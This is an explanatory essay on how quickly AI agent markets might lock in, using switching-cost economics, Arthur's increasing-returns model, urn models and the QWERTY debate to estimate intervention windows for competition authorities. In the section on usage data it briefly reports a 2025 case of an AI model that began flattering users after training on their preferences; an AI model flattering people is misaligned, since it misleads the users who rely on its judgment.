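# How fast AI agent markets may lock in, and how long intervention can still work

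## What it means for an AI agent market to lock in

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks for a user, such as writing code, booking a trip or buying groceries. Several companies sell competing agents, and most users can still switch between them. Some earlier digital markets began with several rivals and ended with one or two firms that newcomers could no longer displace. Economists call that end state lock-in. It is uncertain whether AI agent markets are heading toward lock-in, or how fast. The speed would determine how long governments could still change the outcome.

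Suppose a woman has used the same agent for two years. Its memory holds her past conversations, her dietary rules and how she likes letters to her landlord worded. She lets it spend up to £200 without asking, and she has connected it to her email, calendar, bank and pharmacy. A rival then releases a slightly better and cheaper agent. She can open an account in a minute, but the new agent starts with none of this, and rebuilding it might take months. Or suppose a freight company has built its invoicing, customs forms and customer replies on one supplier's agent. The company's instructions, tests and access rights all fit that product, so a rival's offer has to be much better before the managers will switch.

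The Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), the French competition authority's opinion on AI agents, describes what users lose when they switch agents. A private user has to learn a new environment and loses her conversation history and the "project" spaces that store her working rules. A firm temporarily loses productivity and has to retrain staff and connect the new agent to its tools. Some companies that answered the authority's consultation also cited security clearances, data-governance rules and multi-year contracts.

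Few private users are in that position yet. According to *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026), all the large AI companies have released easy-to-use personal agents since the middle of 2026. Someone who started using one then will have two years of memory to lose in the summer of 2028.

### Four markets

Agents differ from chatbots in their ability to act. The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, considers an assistant an agent once it can set objectives, plan, coordinate other agents and operate external systems with little or no intervention from the user. The economics paper *The Coasean singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of human principals. In practice the line is blurry, and the French authority uses "agent" for both kinds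 of product. The combined share of more than 84% of the sector that it found for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in May 2026 therefore includes chatbots.

That figure also lumps together products that compete for different customers. It makes more sense to think of four markets.

General consumer assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, take on whatever a person asks. Their makers usually give away a basic version and charge for a stronger one. Colville describes the ambition as a single assistant that replaces dozens of apps and websites.

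Workplace and coding agents work inside a firm's own systems. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read, change and run the code in a developer's files, and Claude Cowork does clerical work on local documents, such as renaming files or extracting data from them.

Agents that shop and pay are the least developed of the four. In July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence knew of no agent in France that could complete a whole purchase on its own. Agents recommended a product and sent the user to the merchant's site to pay. For agents to complete purchases, merchants, delivery firms and payment services must adapt their systems. American Express and others had begun to build the tools for this in the United States.

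The last market is for protocols, the shared technical rules by which agents exchange data and instructions with outside services. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed and later placed under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. By the end of 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active MCP servers, each connecting agents to a service. At least two protocols compete in shopping. Under Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a merchant publishes a file on its own site stating what it offers. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments firm Stripe, a merchant has to apply to join and then submit its catalogue regularly. Both are open source, but the Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the people running the programme more control over who takes part.

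One AI agent market may lock in while another stays open. Shopping agents have a route to dominance that coding agents lack, because coding agents don't bargain with anyone. *Fueling Concentration* (Agranat and Gal, 2025) points out that when many buyers hand their purchasing to one agent, it can bargain for all of them at once. Better terms then attract more buyers, which further increases the agent's bargaining power.

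The market may well converge on a single protocol, which could help competition elsewhere. If every service supports one open protocol, a new agent can reach all of them from its first day. But convergence hurts competition if one company controls the protocol. Some online retailers told the Autorité de la concurrence that whoever controls the technical standard will control the sector.

### What holds users in place

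A product has a network effect when its users benefit from other people using it. The effect is direct when users can reach each other, as with telephones, and indirect when more users attract more compatible products. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives the example of computer hardware, where each new owner makes it more worthwhile to write software that all owners can use.

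AI agents seem to have only indirect network effects. The Autorité de la concurrence notes that nobody benefits immediately when a neighbour starts using ChatGPT, which it says may help new competitors. But a large user base attracts software makers, financial services and advertisers, and provides usage data that can improve the product.

A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time, data or habit by moving to a rival. Klemperer's examples are closing a bank account, learning a new software package and abandoning an airline's frequent-flyer scheme. Each user bears these costs separately. Network effects add another cost, because a user who leaves alone also loses whatever other users had attracted to the product. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, call these "collective switching costs". The woman with the two-year memory could overcome her own switching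 cost with a few weekends of tedious work, but she can't make her pharmacy support the rival agent.

Switching costs alone don't necessarily produce a dominant firm. If a firm must charge old and new customers the same price, a large installed base (the users it already has) gives it a reason to charge more, since most of those users will stay and pay. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. It lets an entrant undercut the leader among people choosing for the first time, so large shares tend to shrink. But this depends on a supply of first-time customers. Once nearly everyone has an agent, an entrant has to win users from other firms.

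Multi-homing, the use of two or more competing products side by side, weakens lock-in. It is common among users of AI agents, partly because the basic versions are free. But it protects users less than it appears to. A person who asks one agent for recipes and another for legal advice may still be unable to swap them, because each holds the history for its own tasks.

Default placement works earlier, before users compare products. A default is the product preinstalled or preselected on a device or in a browser or application. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta has put its assistant inside WhatsApp, which has about three billion users.

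Portability is a user's ability to take data, history and settings to a rival. In March 2026 Anthropic began promoting a simple portability tool. The user pastes a prepared request into her old agent, which writes out what it has stored about her, and she copies the answer into Claude. Google offered a very similar tool in France by May. The Autorité de la concurrence found the tools useful but limited, because they suit someone who is leaving for good rather than using two agents in parallel, and because the old supplier could block them by instructing its agent to refuse. The tools also can't transfer a bank's authorisation, since they move only text, such as a user's preferences.

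Interoperability is the ability of competing products to work with each other and with the same outside services. A rival agent may have formal access to a company's email and documents but a worse connection than the agent made by the email system's owner. Several firms told the French authority that the agent built into a suite often has more direct access to the suite's applications and data.

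### High concentration, tipping and lock-in

Three different situations can produce the same large market share, and they call for different responses. A large share alone therefore doesn't show that competition is over.

High concentration means only that a few firms have most of the users. A market in which three coding agents hold 90% would still be open if developers changed agents whenever a better model came out and a newcomer had recently taken a fifth of the market in six months.

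Tipping is the phase in which a firm's lead helps it gain more users, and the market moves towards one or two firms. For example, two shopping agents might each have half the users until one signs a discount deal with a big supermarket and reaches 55%. Other retailers then offer it better terms than they offer its rival, so 65% of new users choose it, and its larger share gets it even better terms. The rival could still recover with a good product and a lot of money, but recovery gets more expensive every month.

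Lock-in is the state after tipping, in which a rival of equal or better quality cannot win users at a realistic cost. Suppose the leading consumer assistant has 80% of users, and a competitor launches one that reviewers prefer and makes it free for a year. Hardly anybody switches, because each person would have to rebuild years of stored memory, and half the services they use connect only to the leader.

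The words "at a realistic cost" are needed because, as Farrell and Klemperer write, "lock-in is seldom absolute". A big enough subsidy or a radically better technology can dislodge almost anyone. Some economists also doubt that lock-in is common. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute both the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, and the wider importance of network effects. Klemperer thinks their view of network effects is probably a minority one. He points out that the QWERTY argument holds even if no better keyboard ever appeared, because one might have, and nothing in the market gave early typists a reason to wait for it.

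### The intervention window

The intervention window is the period in which a government action can still change, at moderate cost, which company ends up dominant. Four dates define it: when a lead starts to feed on itself, when the market reaches lock-in, when a government acts, and when that action takes effect. A court order that forces a company to open its connections to rivals has no effect until engineers build the connections and users notice them. An action must take effect before lock-in to be worth much, so if it takes a year to have an effect, the last useful day to act is a year before lock-in.

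The time to intervene can be tight. Suppose an investigation takes three years and the resulting order needs another 18 months to take effect, for a total of four and a half years.

| | Slow market | Fast market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead starts to feed on itself | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Lock-in | January 2031 | January 2029 |
| Last useful date for the order | July 2029 | July 2027 |
| Last useful date to open the investigation | July 2026 | July 2024 |

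Even in the slow market, officials would have had to open the investigation six months before a self-feeding lead existed. In the fast market, they would have had to open it two and a half years before. A shorter procedure, or measures that take effect during an investigation, would let officials start much later.

The speed of adoption matters because it affects how long courts and regulators have to act. Economic models of tipping usually measure time in adopters, so the market locks in after a certain number of people have chosen, whether that takes two years or twenty. If users arrive twice as fast, lock-in takes half as long, but an investigation takes just as long as before. In France, the share of people using AI services rose fivefold between July 2024 and April 2026. Agranat and Gal warn that the window for effective intervention is narrowing and that reversal will become far harder,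 but they give no date.

Forecasts that AI will raise productivity assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools. The OECD argues that this access depends largely on markets staying open to new entrants and letting users switch at low cost.

Governments should not always act as early as they can. In *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer analyse a policymaker who can intervene once between two competing standards and does not know which is better. They start from a model by the economist Brian Arthur in which people adopt a standard one after another, and each adoption reveals a little about what people prefer. Once one standard's lead passes a certain size, even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose the leader, so later adoptions reveal nothing more about preferences.

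A policymaker who cares mainly about future users should therefore wait until just before that point and then support the laggard enough to halve the leader's advantage. One who cares mainly about present users should act at once if the lead is already large, and back the leader. For policymakers in between, the paper suggests that it may be best not to intervene.

The advice to wait assumes that the policymaker in the model knows exactly where the point of no return lies and that intervention works immediately. Real governments can't meet these conditions, so they need to leave a margin, possibly a wide one, before the point of no return. Waiting still has value, as mobile phone standards show. Europe imposed a single second-generation standard early, while the United States let several compete. Europe had faster take-up and better roaming at first, but the United States later caught up,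 and both of the competing third-generation standards built on CDMA, the technology that had won in the American market.

Acting early can also do damage. Cabral and Salant (2007) argue in *Evolving Technologies and Standardization* that early standardisation weakens the incentive to invest in research, because each firm can free-ride on the others' efforts. Rules can also miss their target as the technology changes. In *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, ICLE, a think tank sceptical of regulation, makes this complaint about recent digital market laws, including the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which legislators wrote without AI specifically in mind.

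In its English summary, *AI agents*, France's Autorité de la concurrence warns that the risks "could materialise rapidly" but also that it is too early for definitive scenarios. It recommends enforcing existing law fully and, where something new is needed, trying guidelines and other non-binding instruments first. That is a sensible way to gain time while the facts are unclear, since a bad guideline is easier to withdraw than a bad statute, though it is also easier for a company to ignore.

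## How increasing returns tip a market, and what sets the speed

How long a market takes to tip depends on how fast new users arrive and how closely they follow earlier users' choices. Two simple models describe the process. In Brian Arthur's model, one product's lead over another changes at random until it becomes too large to reverse. In the urn model, from probability theory, each new customer is more likely to pick a product the more users it already has.

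### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where the first cars all arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets well ahead, everyone else joins it. A dog that ran into the road early on may have determined which side. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four top journals turned the paper down over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

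The model has two new products, A and B, and a large number of people who still use something obsolete. Each person's old equipment breaks down at an unpredictable moment. She must then adopt A or B, and she keeps it for good. Half of the adopters, whom Arthur labels R, naturally prefer A. The other half, labelled S, naturally prefer B. Both products also become more useful with each adoption, for instance because their makers learn from experience. In slightly simplified notation, the payoffs are:

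| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | g + r × (users of A) | r × (users of B) |
| S | s × (users of A) | h + s × (users of B) |

Here g is an R-type's natural preference for A, h is an S-type's natural preference for B, and r and s are the value each existing user adds for R-types and S-types respectively. Suppose an R-type values her preference for A at £50 and gains 50p from each existing user. Her preference is then worth 100 users, so she will choose B once it has over 100 more users than A.

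As long as the two products are close in number of adopters, R-types choose A and S-types choose B. The types arrive in random order, so A's lead follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with equal probability at each arrival.

The walk ends when A's lead passes h/s. From then on even S-types choose A, so every new adopter adds to its lead. Likewise, everyone chooses B once B's lead passes g/r. Mathematicians call these two limits absorbing barriers. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the 1989 version, derives the same barriers and describes them as points of no return.

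With increasing returns, the walk is certain to hit one barrier eventually, but even an observer who knows every preference and payoff can't predict which one, because it depends on the order of arrival. With diminishing returns, the barriers push the lead back towards zero. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it ends up sharing the market with other sources.

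### How many adoptions until lock-in

The expected time to lock-in follows from the theory of random walks. Let U = h/s be the distance from an even start to A's barrier, and L = g/r the distance to B's. Write T(d) for the expected number of further adoptions when A leads by d. The next adoption counts as one and moves the lead up or down with equal probability, so

T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1),

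and T is zero at both barriers. The solution is T(d) = (U − d)(L + d). From an even start d is zero, which leaves U × L, the product of the two distances.

If each type's preference is worth 100 adopters, lock-in therefore takes about 100 × 100 = 10,000 adoptions on average, but the number varies widely. The same assumptions imply that a tenth of such markets would lock in within about 2,600 adoptions and half within about 7,600, while a tenth would still be open after 20,600.

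Because the distances multiply, doubling both preferences quadruples the wait. If each existing user adds twice as much value, both barriers are half as far away and the wait falls to a quarter. Unequal preferences also affect whether A or B wins. If R-types' attachment to A is worth 300 adopters and S-types' attachment to B only 100, A wins three times in four, and the wait averages 30,000 adoptions.

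In this model, market shares give almost no warning of lock-in. With 10,000 adopters and a lead of 100, A has 5,050 users (50.5%) and B has 4,950 (49.5%), but every later adopter will choose A. A's share reaches 80% only after another 14,750 adopters.

Arthur argues that before lock-in, a government can change the result with a small subsidy that shifts a barrier. After lock-in, the gap between the products widens with each adoption, so a subsidy that would once have worked will no longer be enough. In the example, when A's lead reaches 200, bringing an S-type back to B takes a payment worth as much as 100 extra adopters, and attracting an R-type takes one worth 300. Arthur also warns against trying to keep two such products in balance, because a subsidy that is too small won't revive the loser and one that is large enough will drive out the leader.

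### Why one big deal can decide the contest

Ten thousand adoptions is very few for a digital market. But if each person's preference for a product mattered as much to them as a million other adopters, the market would take a trillion adoptions on average to tip, more than a hundred times the world's population. Individuals' independent choices can't tip a large market by luck alone unless people hardly care which product they get, or value other users very highly.

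The market tips much faster when people's choices are correlated. Suppose people adopt in blocks of ten, because a small employer chooses for all its staff, and the other numbers stay the same. The lead now moves ten at a time, so each barrier is only ten steps away. Lock-in takes 10 × 10 = 100 blocks, or 1,000 people instead of 10,000. In general, blocks of m people cut the required number of adoptions by a factor of m. In the extreme case, a single distribution deal brings A more than 100 users and carries the market over the barrier in one step.

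In 1980, Microsoft agreed to supply the operating system for IBM's personal computer. Arthur (1996) writes in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* that nobody could have predicted before the deal which system would dominate. After the deal, IBM's users attracted software developers such as Lotus, whose programs attracted more users.

A shared leaning has a similar effect even if everyone decides alone. If 51% of arrivals are R-types instead of 50%, the expected wait in the 100-adopter example drops from 10,000 to about 4,800, and at 55% it drops to about 1,000. Advertising, a default setting or bad reviews for one product could each produce a leaning of that size. Arthur suggests in a footnote that when adopters all differ, whether one product excludes the other depends crucially on how correlated their preferences are.

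Arthur's barriers are less convincing as a description of large markets because they depend only on the absolute lead, so a lead of 100 users matters as much among 200 million people as among 200. The benefits of adoption also may not keep growing, and Arthur accepts that both products can survive if those benefits level off. For a market expected to have hundreds of millions of users, it makes more sense to model people as responding to the ratio of the two installed bases.

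### The urn model

In the simplest urn model, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923, balls go one at a time into bins, and a bin with twice as many balls is twice as likely to get the next one. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* suggests reading the bins as competing products and the balls as customers. A more general version raises each base to a power. If A and B stand for the two installed bases, the next adopter chooses A with probability

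A^γ / (A^γ + B^γ).

The exponent γ is the feedback strength. Suppose A has 55% of users and B has 45%. At γ = 1, A wins 55% of new adopters, so its share stays the same. At γ = 2, it wins 60% and its share rises. At γ = 0.5, it wins 52.5% and its share falls.

The long-run outcome depends on which side of 1 the exponent lies:

- If γ is below 1, the shares even out. One product may still keep a small lead for good. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* reports that this is certain to happen when γ lies between ½ and 1, although neither product gets a monopoly.
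- If γ is exactly 1, the shares settle down at a level that depends on chance. A market might end at 70:30 or 52:48 and then stay there.
- If γ is above 1, one product eventually gets every new adopter.

*Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) gives the exact condition for monopoly in a more general model. Let F(j) be the pull of a product with j users. A monopoly is certain if the sum of 1/F(j) over all values of j is finite, and impossible otherwise. This is because each product can be modeled as gaining users independently, with an average wait of 1/F(j) before the next one. If the waits add up to a finite time, a product can gain unlimited users in that time, and once one product does so, its rival stops gaining users. When F(j) is j^γ, the sum is finite only for γ above 1.

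The theorem concerns a market that grows forever, so it doesn't show when the monopoly will come, and the wait may be very long. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) finds that the chance of the losing product ending up with more than w users shrinks in proportion to w^−(γ−1) when w is large. At γ = 1.5, making w a hundred times larger makes this outcome only ten times less likely, so the loser can build a very large business before it stops growing.

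### From 55:45 to 80:20

If the leader's share is ½ + e, where e is a small lead, its chance of winning the next adopter is about ½ + γe. Its share of new adopters therefore exceeds its existing share by about (γ − 1)e, so when total adoption grows by 1%, the lead grows by about (γ − 1)%. This means a small lead grows in proportion to total adoption raised to the power γ − 1. At γ = 2, the lead doubles each time total adoption doubles, while at γ = 1.5, total adoption has to quadruple for the lead to double.

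This shortcut fails for large leads, since no share can exceed 100%. An exact solution exists if nobody switches and chance averages out. Each product then gains users in proportion to its base raised to γ, so dA/dB = (A/B)^γ, where A is the leader's base and B is its rival's. Integrating shows that B^(1−γ) − A^(1−γ) stays constant as the market grows.

When γ = 2 and the leader's share is x, total adoption is proportional to 1/(1 − x) − 1/x. This expression is 0.404 at a share of 55% and 3.75 at 80%, so the market has to grow 9.3-fold, or 3.2 doublings, for the leader's share to rise from 55% to 80%.

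For γ = 1.5, total adoption is proportional to the square of 1/√(1 − x) − 1/√x. That difference rises from 0.142 to 1.118, a factor of 7.86, so total adoption grows about 62-fold (7.86²), or 5.9 doublings.

The same method gives the other rows of this table, for a leader that starts with 55% of users:

| Feedback strength γ | Leader's share of next adopters | Doublings needed to reach 80% | Growth in total adoption |
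| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 65% | 1.9 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 60% | 3.2 | 9-fold |
| 1.5 | 57% | 5.9 | 62-fold |
| 1.2 | 56% | 14.3 | 20,000-fold |
| 1 | 55% | Share stays at 55% | – |

The first column matters much more than the second might suggest. A leader that wins 60% of new adopters can tip a market within a few years of fast growth. If it wins 56%, the market will almost certainly run out of new adopters before it tips.

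Tipping also looks slow at the start. At γ = 2, a leader with 55% of 10 million users has 60% when the market reaches 20 million, 68% at 40 million and 78% at 80 million. The first doubling adds five points and the third adds ten. The speed also depends on the starting lead. A market split 51:49 reaches 80:20 after its users double 5.5 times, while one split 60:40 needs only 2.2 doublings.

Chance matters most while there are few users, and ignoring it is reasonable once the installed base is large. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, proves that when γ is above 1 and the starting number of balls is large, a bin with more than half of them will very probably never fall much below its starting share.

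### Doublings instead of years

These calculations are in doublings of adoption, not years. The 3.2 doublings at γ = 2 take about ten years if adoption doubles every three years, a little over three years if it doubles every year, and 19 months if it doubles every six months.

Arthur doesn't give a general figure in years either. In his 1996 article, he writes that "for a year or two" nobody could tell whether CP/M, DOS or Apple's Macintosh would win the contest between operating systems. This is a remark about one market rather than a result of his model, and it is imprecise, since the Macintosh only went on sale in 1984.

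Whether a market tips while it is growing depends on how much growth remains when the lead appears. If one in ten potential users has adopted, the number of users can double only 3.3 more times. By the time everyone has adopted, a leader that started with a 55% share would have 81% at γ = 2, but only 65% at γ = 1.5.

Very fast growth may weaken the feedback a little. The calculation assumes that each adopter responds to current shares, but people often go by last year's reputation. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) studies markets in which many adopters arrive together and choose independently. If each doubling came as one such wave, at γ = 2 the leader would need five doublings instead of 3.2 to get from 55% to 80%. With a wave every six months, that would still take only two and a half years.

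### Expectations, inertia and better rivals

Adopters in both models look only at the past. Real buyers also consider which product will have the most users in three years. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro made such expectations central to the economics of networks in the 1980s. David (1985) cites their work in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* to support the idea that a system can win merely because buyers expect it to.

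Suppose that a product is worth £10 a month on its own and another £20 if everybody uses it. A better rival is worth £15 on its own, plus the same £20 if everybody uses it. Someone who expects everybody to stay with the old product compares £30 with £15 and stays, while someone who expects everybody to move compares £10 with £35 and moves. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it. The market might therefore switch to the rival in weeks, with no doubling, or stay with the worse product indefinitely.

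Firms try to influence these expectations. Arthur's 1996 article lists early product announcements, talk of future partnerships and "vaporware", meaning products that don't yet exist. The audience includes competitors as well as customers, because a firm that believes someone else will win may give up before the market has tipped.

In 1985, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner described a problem they called excess inertia, which can arise when users don't know each other's preferences. Each might be willing to follow others to a better product but unwilling to go first, so nobody moves. In a 1986 paper they showed that the opposite can happen when newcomers rush to a new product and strand the people who still use the old one. Inertia delays tipping if people put off choosing any product, but once there is a leader, inertia makes it harder to displace.

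Switching costs also affect the speed. The doubling calculation assumes that nobody switches, which is realistic if switching costs are high. If they are low, existing users can choose again, so a market can tip even after it stops growing. Suppose a quarter of users reconsider each year and follow the same rule as new ones. At γ = 2, a market with no growth then takes about nine years to go from 55:45 to 80:20. Higher switching costs would slow this down, but they would also protect any existing lead, even from a better rival. Farrell and Klemperer's collective switching costs add to that protection.

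The models also hold quality constant, although a rival may improve enough to overtake the leader. Hanna Halaburda, Bruno Jullien and Yaron Yehezkel examined this in *Dynamic Competition with Network Externalities* (2020). In their model, users expect last period's winner to win again unless a rival's offer is good enough to overcome that expectation. A better platform may accept losses now so that users expect it to win later. The better platform wins if the contest has a known last period and both firms care enough about future profits. If the contest has no fixed end, either platform may keep dominating.

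The urn model can show how much better the rival would have to be. Let q be the number of adopters the rival would win for each one the leader won if their bases were equal. The rival gains share only if q is greater than the ratio of the two bases raised to γ − 1:

| Leader's position | q needed at γ = 1.5 | q needed at γ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55:45 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 60:40 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 80:20 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
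| 90:10 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

A q of 4 is a high requirement, because four out of five people would have to prefer the rival on equal terms. Arthur's rule of thumb is that a newcomer often has to be two or three times better in price, speed or convenience to dislodge a locked-in product. His figures measure how much better the product is rather than how many people would choose it, so they are only loosely comparable with q.

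In this version of the model, overtaking the leader gets steadily more expensive until no realistic rival can afford it, rather than suddenly becoming impossible as it does at Arthur's barrier. It makes sense to think of the intervention window as closing gradually too, because a government that acts at a 60:40 split needs to give rivals much less help than one that acts at 80:20.

Arthur writes that a lock-in lasts only as long as its wave of technology. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he described Microsoft's dominance of personal computing and the arrival of new companies offering web services. A firm may win a market completely and then find that the market matters less. But this helps users little if the wave lasts ten years, or if the same firm gets a head start in the next one.

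### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In David's account, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged his typewriter's keys to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and settled most of the remaining details. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon found designs that avoided jamming, and some used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

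Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's layout from the beginning. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought machines that typists could use. Other manufacturers switched to QWERTY because they could change a keyboard cheaply, while typists couldn't easily change their habits. David dates the lock-in to the mid-1890s, about twenty years after Remington began production. He cites wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

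In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990; abstract posted by a reader under Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong*, 2017), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's keyboard. From typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early contests between keyboards, they concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Galbraith and Kay's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) argues that the layout came from deliberate, creative design. If so, QWERTY is also a poor example of a historical accident.

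Their broader objection would stand even if they were wrong about keyboards. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divide path dependence, the influence of early events on later outcomes, into three degrees. They illustrate each with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats:

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. VHS and Beta were equally good, say, and the market happened to settle on VHS.
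- Second-degree path dependence leads to regret, but nobody could have known better. Beta turned out to be superior only after buyers had committed themselves to VHS.
- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable mistake. People had enough information to see that Beta was better and a feasible way to get it, but the market chose VHS anyway.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common. They think the third should be rare, because a known loss gives somebody a reason to fix it. If 1,000 users would each gain £50 by all moving to a better product, its owner could pay each of them £20 to move, charge them £40 later and make a profit. If organising the move costs more than the £50,000 at stake, staying put is the efficient choice. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their complaint that David's picture of markets contains "no guarantees, no rental markets,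 no mergers, no loss-leader pricing, no advertising". Sellers of new technology use these methods all the time.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't adopted a better keyboard if one existed. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, considers this kind of argument circular because it says markets can't fail since, if they did, markets would fix the failure. What is profitable for one company may differ from what would be best for everybody. David's 1985 essay had already given a possible answer to McCloskey's question, which is that an employer has little reason to pay for training that typists can take to their next job. The Navy, not an ordinary employer, ran the retraining experiment.

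David also asks why the burden of proof should fall on only one side. Sceptics want proof that the losses from lock-in are large, but they haven't shown that the losses are small. Measuring them would require simulating the path the economy didn't take, which is very hard. He regards QWERTY as a useful illustration of a mechanism, not as a measure of how often it does serious damage. His *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, which puts him closer to his critics than the tone of the dispute suggests.

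Early critics, though not Liebowitz and Margolis in particular, made a similar objection to Arthur. They told him that increasing returns would be rare in practice and that traders would quickly compete them away. By the mid-1980s he had concluded that increasing returns were the normal condition of high technology, because development is expensive while copies are cheap, users need compatible products, and training ties people to what they know. This is a good answer to the claim that increasing returns are rare, but a weaker one to the claim that *harmful* lock-in is rare, since a market can tip to the best product.

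Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is strongest where a well-funded company owns the better product and can afford to subsidise users until it catches up. It is weaker where the gains from switching would go to many people who can't coordinate, such as typists and their employers. Even where the objection holds, it affects how much damage lock-in does, not how quickly markets tip. Users can still be worse off with a single supplier that won by having the best product.

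Arthur favours "a high degree of regulatory restraint", because the hope of temporary dominance encourages firms to take risks. He makes an exception for companies that already control operating systems, standards or neighbouring technologies. He thinks they shouldn't get a head start when a new market opens, and that every competitor should have fair access to the technologies it needs.

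## What drives concentration among AI agents, and what works against it

The available evidence on AI agents describes mechanisms that could push the feedback strength γ above or below 1, but it doesn't measure γ. Seven of these mechanisms could favour a leader. They vary a lot in strength, and some matter in only one or two of the four markets.

### Pooled buying power

Agranat and Gal describe a loop in which a shopping agent gets better terms by pooling its users' purchases, and those terms attract more buyers. The loop depends on the agent's ability to take its users' business elsewhere. It can also attract people who already use a smaller agent.

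In one example, an agent that represents 25% of buyers negotiates with the American retailer Target. A 25% share is well below the level at which competition law usually treats a firm as dominant, but Target may accept the agent's terms to avoid losing a large part of its sales. The agent can also pool purchases of unrelated products. If it represents 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers, it can bargain over all three at once, even though none of these shares looks alarming. An agent that sells on behalf of many merchants could use the same tactic against buyers.

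Whether a bigger agent gets a bigger discount is less clear. Suppose a retailer makes 20p of gross profit on each pound of sales, and an agent can divert 40% of its users' spending to other shops. If those users spend £25 million at the retailer, refusing a deal costs it £10 million in sales and £2 million in profit. The retailer would therefore offer discounts worth up to £2 million, or 8% of what the users spend, to keep those sales. If an agent's users spend only £5 million, refusing a deal costs the retailer £400,000 in profit, which is also 8% of their spending.

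So an agent's size helps only if the harm to a retailer grows faster than the number of customers it loses, or if small agents can't get a deal at all. Both are plausible. A shop might be able to replace 2% of its customers through extra advertising but have no way to replace 10%, and it may not spend staff time negotiating with an agent that brings in very few. But the advantage may then level off. If retailers offered their best terms to any agent with a tenth of their sales, several agents could get them, and the market would not have to end up with just one.

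The loop also stalls if the agent's maker keeps the discount instead of passing it on, a risk that Agranat and Gal acknowledge. Skill may matter as well as size. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite an experiment in which different AI agents got very different deals, so a small company with a better negotiator might beat a large one. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) worry that this would start an arms race favouring whoever has the most computing power, data and skilled staff.

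Agranat and Gal's argument is theoretical, and no market evidence supports it yet. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), agents send French online merchants less than 5% of their traffic, though some companies the authority consulted expect close to 25% by 2030. Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents, as Amazon has done by blocking outside agents from Google, Meta, Perplexity and OpenAI, among others. In March 2026 an American court ordered Perplexity to stop making automated purchases in Amazon's shop, but by July the order was on hold during an appeal. Amazon says it needs to be able to identify agents to protect its customers, while Perplexity says Amazon is protecting its advertising revenue.

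### Usage data and stored memory

A company can use its users' requests, corrections and complaints to find and fix its agent's failures, and the improved agent then attracts more users. The Autorité de la concurrence thinks this could strengthen established companies, especially in general-purpose and news agents. Owning a search engine adds to the advantage, because it helps an agent find recent and reliable sources. The effect is weaker in professional work, where an agent's usefulness depends more on the client's own files.

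Agranat and Gal doubt that data is the main barrier to entry. Companies can copy or buy much of it, some of it soon goes out of date, and each additional batch improves a system less than the last. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) go further and call user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". They argue that AI models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This takes well-designed practice problems and virtual environments, not a large number of customers. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models began to flatter people.

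This argument is stronger for models than for the agents built on them. A coding agent can practise on problems that a computer checks automatically. It is harder to build a realistic copy of 10,000 shops, with their failed payments, missing parcels and refund rules, so a shopping agent may learn things from real use that it can't learn in practice runs. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again as training extends to more kinds of tasks. Their example is a model that learns an electrician's work by directing a person over video.

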